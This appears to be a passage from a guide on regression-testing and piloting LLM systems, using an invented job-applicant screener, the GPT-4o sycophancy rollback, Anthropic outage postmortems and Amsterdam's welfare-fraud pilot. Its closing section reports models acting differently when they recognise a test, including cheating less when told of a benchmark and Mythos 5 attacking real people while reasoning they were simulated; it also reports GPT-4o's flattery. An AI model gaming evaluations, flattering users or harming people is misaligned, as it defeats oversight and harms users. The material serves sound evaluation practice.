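1. Freeze a suite of cases from the accuracy, fairness and adversarial tests, together with past failures.
2. Run the old and new versions on every case, several times each.
3. Compare the results case by case, separating gains (wrong before, right now) from negative flips (right before, wrong now).
4. Check each risk category against a limit written down beforehand.
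5. Read the negative flips, then release the new version, fix it or roll back to the old one.

The two versions don't have to produce identical text. If the screener writes summaries, testers can accept new wording as long as the summary still gives the licence's expiry date correctly. Zhou likewise looks for broken requirements, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends a separate limit for each category of risk, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. In the paper's example, an assistant that writes code must pass more than 95% of the tests of its database code, format every structured output correctly and commit no security violations. If it misses any limit, the team reviews the update before adopting it.

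The categories should include abilities that the supplier's release notes don't mention. OpenAI promoted GPT-5.2 mainly for technical work such as coding and spreadsheets. Futurism cites a reviewer who found its tone flatter and its translations worse. This is only one person's impression, but an employer that receives applications in several languages would want to check translation for itself.

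The suite should also include some metamorphic tests, which alter an input and check that the model still responds as it should. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) presents a tool that uses these tests to compare versions of a text classifier, for example by adding extra spaces or typing errors that shouldn't affect the answer. The tool measures how often each version passes, using only the cases that both versions got right before the alteration.

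In a test on four successive versions of a classifier, the tool flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release under the tool's rules. In one update, accuracy on the original text rose from 46% to 73%, but the share of answers that stayed the same after the tool added spaces to the text fell from 69% to 45%. The classifiers were far smaller than today's LLMs, so these rates may not apply to the screener. But an update could also make the screener more accurate and less stable, and an accuracy test alone wouldn't show the loss of stability.

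### The screener's update

Suppose the supplier replaces the screener's LLM, and the testers run both versions five times on the 2,000 labelled applications. They take each version's majority decision on each application. The results are (invented data):

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old version right | 1,612 | 90 | 1,702 |
| Old version wrong | 110 | 188 | 298 |
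| Total | 1,722 | 278 | 2,000 |

Accuracy has risen from 85.1% to 86.1%, with 110 gains and 90 negative flips. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used in their study of names, can check whether chance explains the difference. It uses only the 200 applications that one version gets right and the other gets wrong:

χ² = (gains − negative flips)² ÷ (gains + negative flips)

This gives 20² ÷ 200, or 2.0. If gains and negative flips were equally likely, a difference at least this large would occur about 16% of the time (p ≈ 0.16), so the improvement isn't significant at the 5% level. Gao and colleagues' more cautious form, which subtracts 1 before squaring, gives 1.8, which isn't significant either.

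Comparing the versions on the same applications also gives a more precise estimate of the improvement. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 2.4. If the testers had used a different set of 2,000 applications for each version, the margin of error would have been 2.2 points instead of 1.4.

Splitting the results by sex gives a very different picture:

| | Applications | Gains | Negative flips | Old accuracy | New accuracy | McNemar's χ² |
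|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Men | 1,200 | 80 | 30 | 85.0% | 89.2% | 22.7 |
| Women | 800 | 30 | 60 | 85.3% | 81.5% | 10.0 |
| All | 2,000 | 110 | 90 | 85.1% | 86.1% | 2.0 |

The new version is better for men and worse for women, so the overall result changes little. The p-value for women is about 0.002, which would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 30 comparisons. The testers therefore need to repeat the full comparison of error rates between groups.

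The employer had set these limits before the test (invented data):

| Risk category | Limit | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | Accuracy at most 1 point lower | 1.0 point higher | Pass |
| Men | Accuracy at most 2 points lower | 4.2 points higher | Pass |
| Women | Accuracy at most 2 points lower | 3.8 points lower | Fail |
| Past failures, such as expired licences (25 cases) | No negative flips | None | Pass |
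| Attacks that once worked (9 cases, 20 tries each) | No successes | None | Pass |

The update fails because of the result for women. The testers next read the 60 women's applications that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose 41 of them mention part-time work, and the new LLM counts two years at 20 hours a week as one year of experience, although the job description counts calendar years. The supplier could correct this by adding a sentence to the instructions. That would be another change, so the testers would rerun the whole suite and then try the corrected version on applications that nobody had used to find the fault.

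If the supplier can't fix the problem, the employer can keep the old version, but it would lose the 110 gains, 80 of which are for men. It might avoid this loss by sending the affected applications to a recruiter, but only if it can identify them reliably.

A much smaller suite would probably have missed the problem. With 200 applications and the same rates, the 80 women would have three gains and six negative flips, and a split at least that uneven arises by chance about half the time. But running 2,000 applications five times for every minor edit may cost too much. Hossain and colleagues' tool offers a quick check on a small sample for routine changes and a full run before a release. The employer could do the same, as long as it also does a full run for any new LLM.

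### Two ways to count negative flips

The 90 negative flips are 5.3% of the 1,702 applications that the old version got right, or 4.5% of all 2,000. Both figures are called the "negative flip rate". *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases the old version got right, which gives the chance that a correct answer becomes wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) divides by all cases, which gives the share of all results that got worse.

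The two figures are close for the screener because it was usually right before the update, but they can differ widely for a less accurate system. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models grade passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. They kept the prompts fixed and compared the grades with human ones. They report a flip rate of 28.0% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini with one of the prompts.

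The paper describes the 28.0% flip rate as the share of the older model's correct grades that the newer model got wrong, but its accuracy figures are inconsistent with that. Agreement with the human grades fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries and from 60.3% to 38.7% on the other, so the newer model must have got at least about 36% of the formerly correct grades wrong. The 28.0% makes sense only as a share of all grades, which would mean the newer model got wrong about half of those the older one had got right. Anyone quoting a flip rate should also give the counts.

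Comparing flip rates between updates raises another difficulty, because a version that makes more mistakes has more chances to produce negative flips. Ricci and colleagues allow for this with a relative rate:

relative flip rate = (negative flips ÷ all cases) ÷ (old accuracy × new error rate)

The second bracket is the negative flip rate we would expect if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated. For the screener, it is 0.851 × 0.139, or 11.8%. The relative rate is 4.5 ÷ 11.8, or 0.38, so the update produced about 38% as many negative flips as we would expect from unrelated mistakes.

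Ricci and colleagues also show that a developer can reduce negative flips during training. They replaced an image classifier with a larger one that also had to recognise new categories. On the original categories, the error rate fell from 25.6% to 22.3%, but 6.1% of all cases were negative flips. They then trained the larger classifier partly to copy the old one where it had been right, and to favour the old categories. This cut negative flips to 3.5%. An employer that rents an LLM can't retrain it this way, but it can ask whether the supplier measures negative flips.

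### How the rest of the system affects an update

Yu and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that had the LLM answer a list of questions about each passage before grading it. On the first set of queries, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini raised agreement with the human grades from 39.0% to 45.1% with this prompt, whereas it had lowered agreement by 20 points with the simpler prompt. Because the effect of changing the LLM can depend on the prompt, a supplier's results from another customer's prompt are weak evidence about the screener.

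Small updates caused fewer negative flips, but the number was not always small. Updating from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash produced negative flips in 2.3% of all grades with the simpler prompt. Going back to an older model could cause more negative flips than the upgrade had. The rate was 6.7% when moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and 21.8% when moving back. We can expect this difference when the newer model is much more accurate, because there are more correct answers to lose. An employer considering an older LLM to save money should test it as thoroughly as a new one.

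### Variation between runs

LLMs can give different answers to the same application, so the update may not have caused all the negative flips. Testers can estimate how many would occur without it by running the old version twice and comparing the results. Suppose two runs of the old screener disagree on 42 of the 2,000 applications. About 21 of these would look like negative flips even though the screener hasn't changed.

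Repeated runs reduce the problem. Suppose an applicant is close to the threshold, and both versions make the right decision 80% of the time. If testers run each version once, there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that the old version is right and the new one wrong, which would falsely count as a negative flip. If they run each version five times and take the majority decision, each is right 94% of the time, and that chance drops to about 5.5%.

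Scoring by majority can also hide a real loss, because an application counts as unchanged even if the old version is right in all five runs and the new one in only three. The testers should therefore list the applications where the number of correct runs has dropped sharply. Testers should also report average accuracy across all runs, since a real applicant gets only one run. For attacks, they should count every success.

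Yu and colleagues checked for random variation by running each Gemini Flash version three times on one set of passages. Overall agreement with the human grades hardly varied (the standard deviation was below 0.1%), so they concluded that the differences they had found between versions were real. This is good evidence for the differences in overall agreement but weaker evidence for the flip rates, because individual grades can change in both directions without affecting the total. Random variation is unlikely to explain a flip rate of 28.0%, but it could explain some of the 2.3%.

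### Can anyone predict which cases will flip?

If testers knew which answers an update was likely to spoil, they could send those cases to a person or back to the old version. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in updates to four families of open models. They considered how confident each model was and how far the new model's probabilities had moved from the old one's. No sign was best for every task and update. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while changes in the probabilities more often helped on harder mathematics and programming.

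The best results also depended on knowing which questions the old model had answered correctly, which nobody knows in live use. Among those questions in a broad multiple-choice set, low confidence from the new model identified negative flips with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85. Without that knowledge, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases to the old model. Only one of the three examples they describe had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points (about three problems) on a 164-problem programming test, and they had chosen the warning sign after seeing the results. In the other examples, going back to the old model also undid some of the new model's correct answers.

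Their models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters. Most of the signs also require access to a model's internal calculations, which suppliers of hosted LLMs rarely give. An employer therefore still has to find negative flips by running the test cases.

The study also helps with choosing those cases. On the multiple-choice questions, negative flips were concentrated where the old model had been least confident. But on one of the programming tests, the old model's confidence was usually little better than chance at predicting which answers would flip. The suite therefore needs some easy applications as well as ones close to the threshold, because testing only borderline applications could miss many of the screener's new mistakes.

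### How OpenAI released a sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who had tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

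OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it in its release process. It released the update because users in a trial liked the answers. The trial was unlikely to reveal sycophancy because people often like being agreed with.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testers should therefore run the suite on the exact combination they plan to release, even if each change has already passed on its own.

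OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April, and it took about 24 hours. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the metrics are good. For the screener, the employer could ask two recruiters who know the old version to read 50 of the new version's summaries before seeing any scores. They might notice a fault that the test suite wasn't designed to find.

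### How Anthropic's server faults escaped its checks

In August and September 2025 some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers because of faults in the servers and software that ran them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that on 5 August the company began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

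Two more faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes made the software drop the most likely next token.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked outputs by hand and released changes to small groups first. It says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that the damage was harder to notice because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

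If 0.8% of the screener's requests go to the wrong server, about 16 of 2,000 test cases will be affected. Even if all 16 results change from right to wrong, accuracy falls by only 0.8 points, half the test's margin of error, so the fault is hard to see in the overall score. Testers would be more likely to spot it by looking at the 16 cases, especially if they had recorded which server handled each one.

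The dropped-token fault also shows why testers should keep cases from past failures. Anthropic had found a similar problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 it removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause, which exposed a deeper fault. This fault appeared only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, so rerunning the old cases on a test server handling few requests might not have revealed it. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

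### A later case with three separate causes

The instruction about shorter answers was one of three changes that reduced the quality of Claude Code in spring 2026. In another, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to cut waiting times. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much faster answers on most tasks, and it decided the trade-off was worth making. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

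On 26 March Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a fault in the change, the software kept deleting reasoning for the rest of the session, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. According to Anthropic, the change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. The fault affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

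InfoQ (2026) also reports that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds from the public one. The company now plans to have more of them use the exact public version and to run a broad set of tests on each model after every change to Claude Code's main instructions. The employer should likewise test the exact version that will screen applicants. If the screener keeps any information between applications, the test suite should also include long sessions and sessions that resume after a break.

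Customers can sometimes measure such changes themselves. InfoQ describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 files recording Claude Code sessions. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but doesn't confirm all her findings. Her audit depended on having those records, so the employer should keep the screener's inputs, outputs and version details for as long as data protection law allows.

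### Unannounced updates and retired versions

An employer can stop a supplier's next model from automatically replacing the old one by pinning the version, which means requesting a particular dated release instead of the latest one. Pinning doesn't prevent other unannounced changes, such as the 2025 server faults that changed Claude's answers without a new model.

Release notes are not a complete safeguard either. OpenAI admits that it didn't actively announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes gave too little detail.

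Chishti and colleagues tested how well a customer could detect changes from outside. They gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through the public website, ran each prompt three to five times, and checked much of the output by hand. Tasks that required a strict data format were less stable across models than tasks involving databases or passwords. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. They suggest an unannounced change could be the cause.

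This is weak evidence of such a change. Some prompts passed in one run and failed in another anyway, so random variation could also explain the difference. The website also didn't give exact version numbers. The study shows that scoring categories separately can reveal faults that an overall score would hide, but it is too small to estimate how often suppliers make unannounced changes.

The employer can check for them by running a small, fixed set of applications every day. Suppose the set has 100 applications, and about two decisions normally change from one day to the next. The supplier's new LLM changed the decision on 200 of the 2,000 test applications, so it would change about ten of the 100, enough to prompt a full regression test. The daily check needs no labels, because it only detects changed decisions. A fault that affected 0.8% of requests would probably go unnoticed.

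Pinning also works only temporarily, because suppliers eventually retire old models. The employer can then neither roll back nor run the old version on new cases. It should therefore save the old version's output from every run of the suite. Hossain and colleagues' tool keeps such a record of the last accepted version. The employer should also start testing the replacement while both versions are available, and could ask for a contract that guarantees advance notice of changes and a period of overlap.

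### Keeping the suite useful

A suite has to stay fixed while testers compare two versions, but it shouldn't go years without an update. Applicants start using new CV layouts, the employer advertises new kinds of job, and attackers find new tricks. Labels can also become wrong. If a job stops requiring a driving licence, an applicant without one may now be qualified. Zhou recommends regularly adding attacks found through new red teaming.

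Testers can replace many of the cases that every version gets right, since these add little to a comparison. They should keep the ones that test for a serious past failure, which could recur. When they revise the suite, they should run the current version on both the old and new suites. Otherwise, a change in the score could come from either the screener or the cases.

Like any test set, a suite becomes less informative if people tune the system to it. If the supplier rewrites the instructions until 80 of the 90 negative flips disappear, those cases can't show whether the general fault has gone. The employer should therefore give the supplier some of the cases to work on and hide the rest. It should replace the hidden cases once the supplier has seen them, or after using their results to choose several rounds of changes.

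### Medical changes approved in advance

In the United States, a medical device maker usually needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Repeating this review for every update would be slow for AI products that makers expect to retrain. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a maker to ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make the changes described in it without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

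In its guidance on AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks the maker for a three-part plan. The first part describes the specific changes the maker intends to make. The second sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, including the data, measures and pass marks. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

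For example, the maker of a tool that finds broken bones in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least as many fractures as the old one on a fixed set of images, and could limit any drop in detection for children or older patients. If the new version failed either requirement, the maker could not release it under the plan. The maker would also generally need a new application to use the tool for a different purpose, such as finding tumours.

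Such a plan is harder to write for a product built on somebody else's LLM. The maker has to describe the changes in advance, but it may not know what the supplier will change or when. The maker would need a pinned version of the model, or a contract that gives it time to test each update before patients' images reach the new model.

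## Piloting: what live use shows that tests do not

The tests described so far use cases that somebody collected or made up beforehand. A pilot uses cases as they arrive, so it can show whether this month's applicants resemble those in the test set. If staff act on the system's outputs, the pilot can also show how they use them.

### Shadow mode, live trials and staged release

In shadow mode, the system processes live cases and records its outputs, but nobody acts on them. The invented employer's recruiters would keep reading every application without seeing the screener's scores. Shadow mode is a good way to start because the tool's mistakes would harm no one. It shows whether the mix of applications has changed, whether the file converter can handle them, and how many people in each group the tool would advance.

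Counting errors takes extra work because live applications arrive without labels. Recruiters need to check a random sample of the applications the tool would have rejected, as well as some it would have advanced. Suppose the tool would have rejected 2,340 of a month's 4,000 applications. Recruiters read a random 400 of those and find 46 qualified applicants, or 11.5%. This implies that the tool would have turned away about 270 qualified people that month, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 200 to 340. If recruiters had read only the applications it advanced, they could have estimated its precision but not how many qualified people it would have rejected.

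Developers can do something similar with chatbots. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes taking de-identified conversations from a recent deployment and rerunning them with a new model before its release. This covers situations that nobody thought to put in a test. But the people in those conversations were replying to the old model, so the method can't show how they would have responded to the new one.

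In a limited live trial, staff act on the system's outputs in some cases and use the old process for the rest. Assigning cases or staff at random makes the comparison fair. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports such a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where 52 clinical officers worked with an LLM and 51 without one. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

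Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were too rare for even a trial of this size to establish whether the LLM helped. An independent review found no sign that the LLM had made care less safe.

The Kenyan trial randomised clinical officers rather than patients. The employer could likewise assign the tool by recruiter rather than by application, because a recruiter who has used it on one application may read the next one differently.

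In a staged release, the system takes over a growing share of cases, perhaps 5%, then 25%, then all of them. Each stage limits how many people a fault can affect, but the early stages reveal only common faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one application in 1,000, the employer needs to run about 3,000 applications through the system. At 5% of its 50,000 applications a year, that would take more than 14 months. At full volume it would take about three weeks, so the employer has to keep checking after the last stage begins and keep the old process usable until those checks are done.

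### How long to run a pilot and when to stop it

A pilot has to last long enough to collect the necessary cases and see how they turn out. To have a good chance of detecting a five-point gap in true positive rates, the screener's testers need about 2,600 women. Women send 40% of the applications, so the testers need about 6,500 applications, which take nearly seven weeks to arrive. If the employer also wants to know whether its hires stay for three months, the pilot has to follow them for that long. A spring pilot would also miss the autumn's graduate applicants, so the testers might need a second period in shadow mode to cover them.

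The employer should record what the recruiter did with each application and the final outcome, in addition to the inputs, outputs, version details and group membership it already keeps. In a sample of cases, recruiters could write down their own decision before seeing the tool's. The employer could then tell how often the tool changed their decisions and whether the changes were for the better.

Before the pilot starts, the employer should write down what would make it stop. Some events justify stopping at once, such as a letter that reveals one applicant's details to another. Others, such as a change in the share of applicants the screener advances, need a numerical limit. The screener advanced 41.5% of the test set, and the employer receives about 960 applications a week. If nothing has changed, the weekly share will stay within three standard errors, or 4.8 points, of that figure in all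 but about one week in 370. A share below 36.7% or above 46.3% should therefore pause the pilot until somebody has explained it. A limit of two standard errors would cause a false alarm about every 22 weeks.

Good early results aren't a reason to finish ahead of schedule, since they may be due to luck.

### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications deserved investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias and outperform its caseworkers. The fullest analysis is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and documents through a public records request.

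Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants, summon them to meetings and visit their homes, though a flag didn't mean rejection. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city expected the tool to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

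Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to the inputs.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. The city had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", but its caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so the model may have learned the caseworkers' biases.

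### Choosing a fairness measure

Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Share flagged | people flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | people wrongly flagged ÷ all people flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
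| False positive rate | people wrongly flagged ÷ all people not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the false discovery rate. The measures can't all be equal across groups that differ in how many people deserve investigation, so the city had to choose one. It picked the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure put too much weight on the model's efficiency.

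The city's reasoning fits the harm, but its measure, false positive share, understated the gap for people who had done nothing wrong. By that measure, a non-Dutch applicant was about 30% more likely than a Dutch one to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants not worth investigating, a non-Dutch applicant was 70% more likely to be flagged (43.88 ÷ 25.86). The figures differ because about 60% of non-Dutch applicants in these data were labelled worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants, which left a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants whom the model could flag wrongly.

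### The first model and its correction

The city ran the first model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts then investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. This form of shadow mode revealed that people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and that men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

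The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before replacing a manual process. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. It gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among cases that deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that didn't. This weakened the link the model could learn between non-Western nationality and a suspicious application. Afterwards, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

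However, the correction substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened too. The city had tried to correct only the differences by nationality.

A council representing welfare recipients had objected from the start. Its advice led the city to remove some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It argued that checking every applicant with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

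### The pilot and its results

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, though the city's own entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias reversed, so that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

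The team had wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. One of the city's former data scientists pointed out that ending the project meant returning to caseworkers the city had found to be biased. But the city couldn't show that the model was fair, and it learned this after 1,600 applications rather than after years of use.

The register still contains the claims the city made before the pilot, including that the model treats groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic. The entry is now marked "Out of use", but a reader would not learn from it that the pilot contradicted those claims.

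### What the data explain

The data explain the extra investigations fairly well. The model had learned from cases of which more than half deserved investigation, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. A standard formula shows how large this effect can be:

live odds = training odds × (live share ÷ (1 − live share)) ÷ (training share ÷ (1 − training share))

Suppose the share of cases that deserve investigation was 50% in training and 7% in live use, and that the scores were true probabilities in training. A score of 0.56 then meant odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27. The odds for an average case would fall from 1 in training to 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or 0.075, in live use. The same score would then mean odds of 1.27 × 0.075, or 0.096, a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of deserving investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

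These figures are illustrative, because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged and nobody knows the true share. But they support Lighthouse Reports' conclusion that the threshold was too low and the city could easily have raised it. The hypothetical employer would face the same problem if its supplier had tuned the screener on shortlisted applicants, most of whom were qualified.

The threshold doesn't explain why the bias reversed. Raising it would have reduced the number of people wrongly flagged, but not necessarily the gap between groups. The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but it wasn't aimed at sex. The 2023 applicants may have differed from earlier ones, or the staff who judged the flagged applications may have applied the label differently.

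The gap could also be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the z-score for the gap would be about 1.4, so chance could easily explain it. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of men and 24.4% of women, the z-score would be 2.1, and chance would be a less likely explanation.

A team facing such a reversal can run the uncorrected model on the same pilot cases. If that model also shows the new bias, the cause is more likely a change in the applicants or the labels than the correction. A second period in shadow mode, on new applications, could have revealed the reversal before it affected anyone.

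Outsiders can't settle the question with the data they have. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters designed tests, and the city ran them and shared only the totals. The reporters saw no sign that the city had altered the figures, but they had to trust it. The city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new results for the corrected model didn't quite match its earlier bias report, although the overall findings were the same. The totals cover one characteristic at a time, so they can't show how the model treated, for example, women from non-Western countries.

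The accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. According to Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. A pilot should have both the model and a person assess the same cases so that their results can be compared.

### People may use a good system badly

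Smart Check's faults were in the model and its data. A system can also do well in tests but fail because of how people use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. For each one, they had to decide what care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions they had considered.

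Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They collected 600 responses from each of the four groups.

When given the scenarios directly, the LLMs named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and significantly worse at naming a condition.

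The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. Participants also often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and participants' final choices were only slightly more accurate.

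Tests without real users didn't predict these failures. On exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with an LLM playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for individual scenarios were unrelated to real people's.

The study used models from 2024, and participants imagined having the symptoms. Newer models may do better, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that they do better with real users.

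Unlike shadow mode, where nobody sees the outputs, a live trial can reveal this kind of failure if it compares the decisions people make with and without the system. For example, the screener's summaries might be accurate but still lead hurried recruiters to skip the application itself. The employer could test for this by including a few summaries with a known omission in a practice session and counting how many recruiters notice.

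### Models may behave differently in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If the model behaves differently as a result, its test scores won't predict how it behaves in use. Using Anthropic's figures, cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2 contained signs inside the model that this awareness had shaped a choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. As cheema notes, Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

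A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior substantially, and that the effect can vary between versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Claude Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls the results very tentative, and they come from only one task.

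Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in live use at OpenAI. The models were working as agents on long tasks and had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable live situations.

Telling the agents that they were being tested did not significantly change their scores, but telling them what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the scores in opposite directions, and the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. Testers should therefore check what a model's reasoning assumes about the test, as well as whether it mentions being tested.

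That reasoning may become less useful as evidence. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The paper follows up one of the institute's security tests in July 2026, during which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

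A pilot can reveal a difference between test and live behaviour if somebody scores the live cases by the same standard as the test cases. Shadow mode is enough for the screener, since the LLM receives the same text whether or not anyone acts on its score. Testers should remove clues that the model is being tested, such as "test" in a file name. A pilot is much less likely to reveal how an agent behaves in rare and dangerous situations, because few will arise. Testers have to stage those situations, and the model may then recognise the test.

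### Agents in a team may check less

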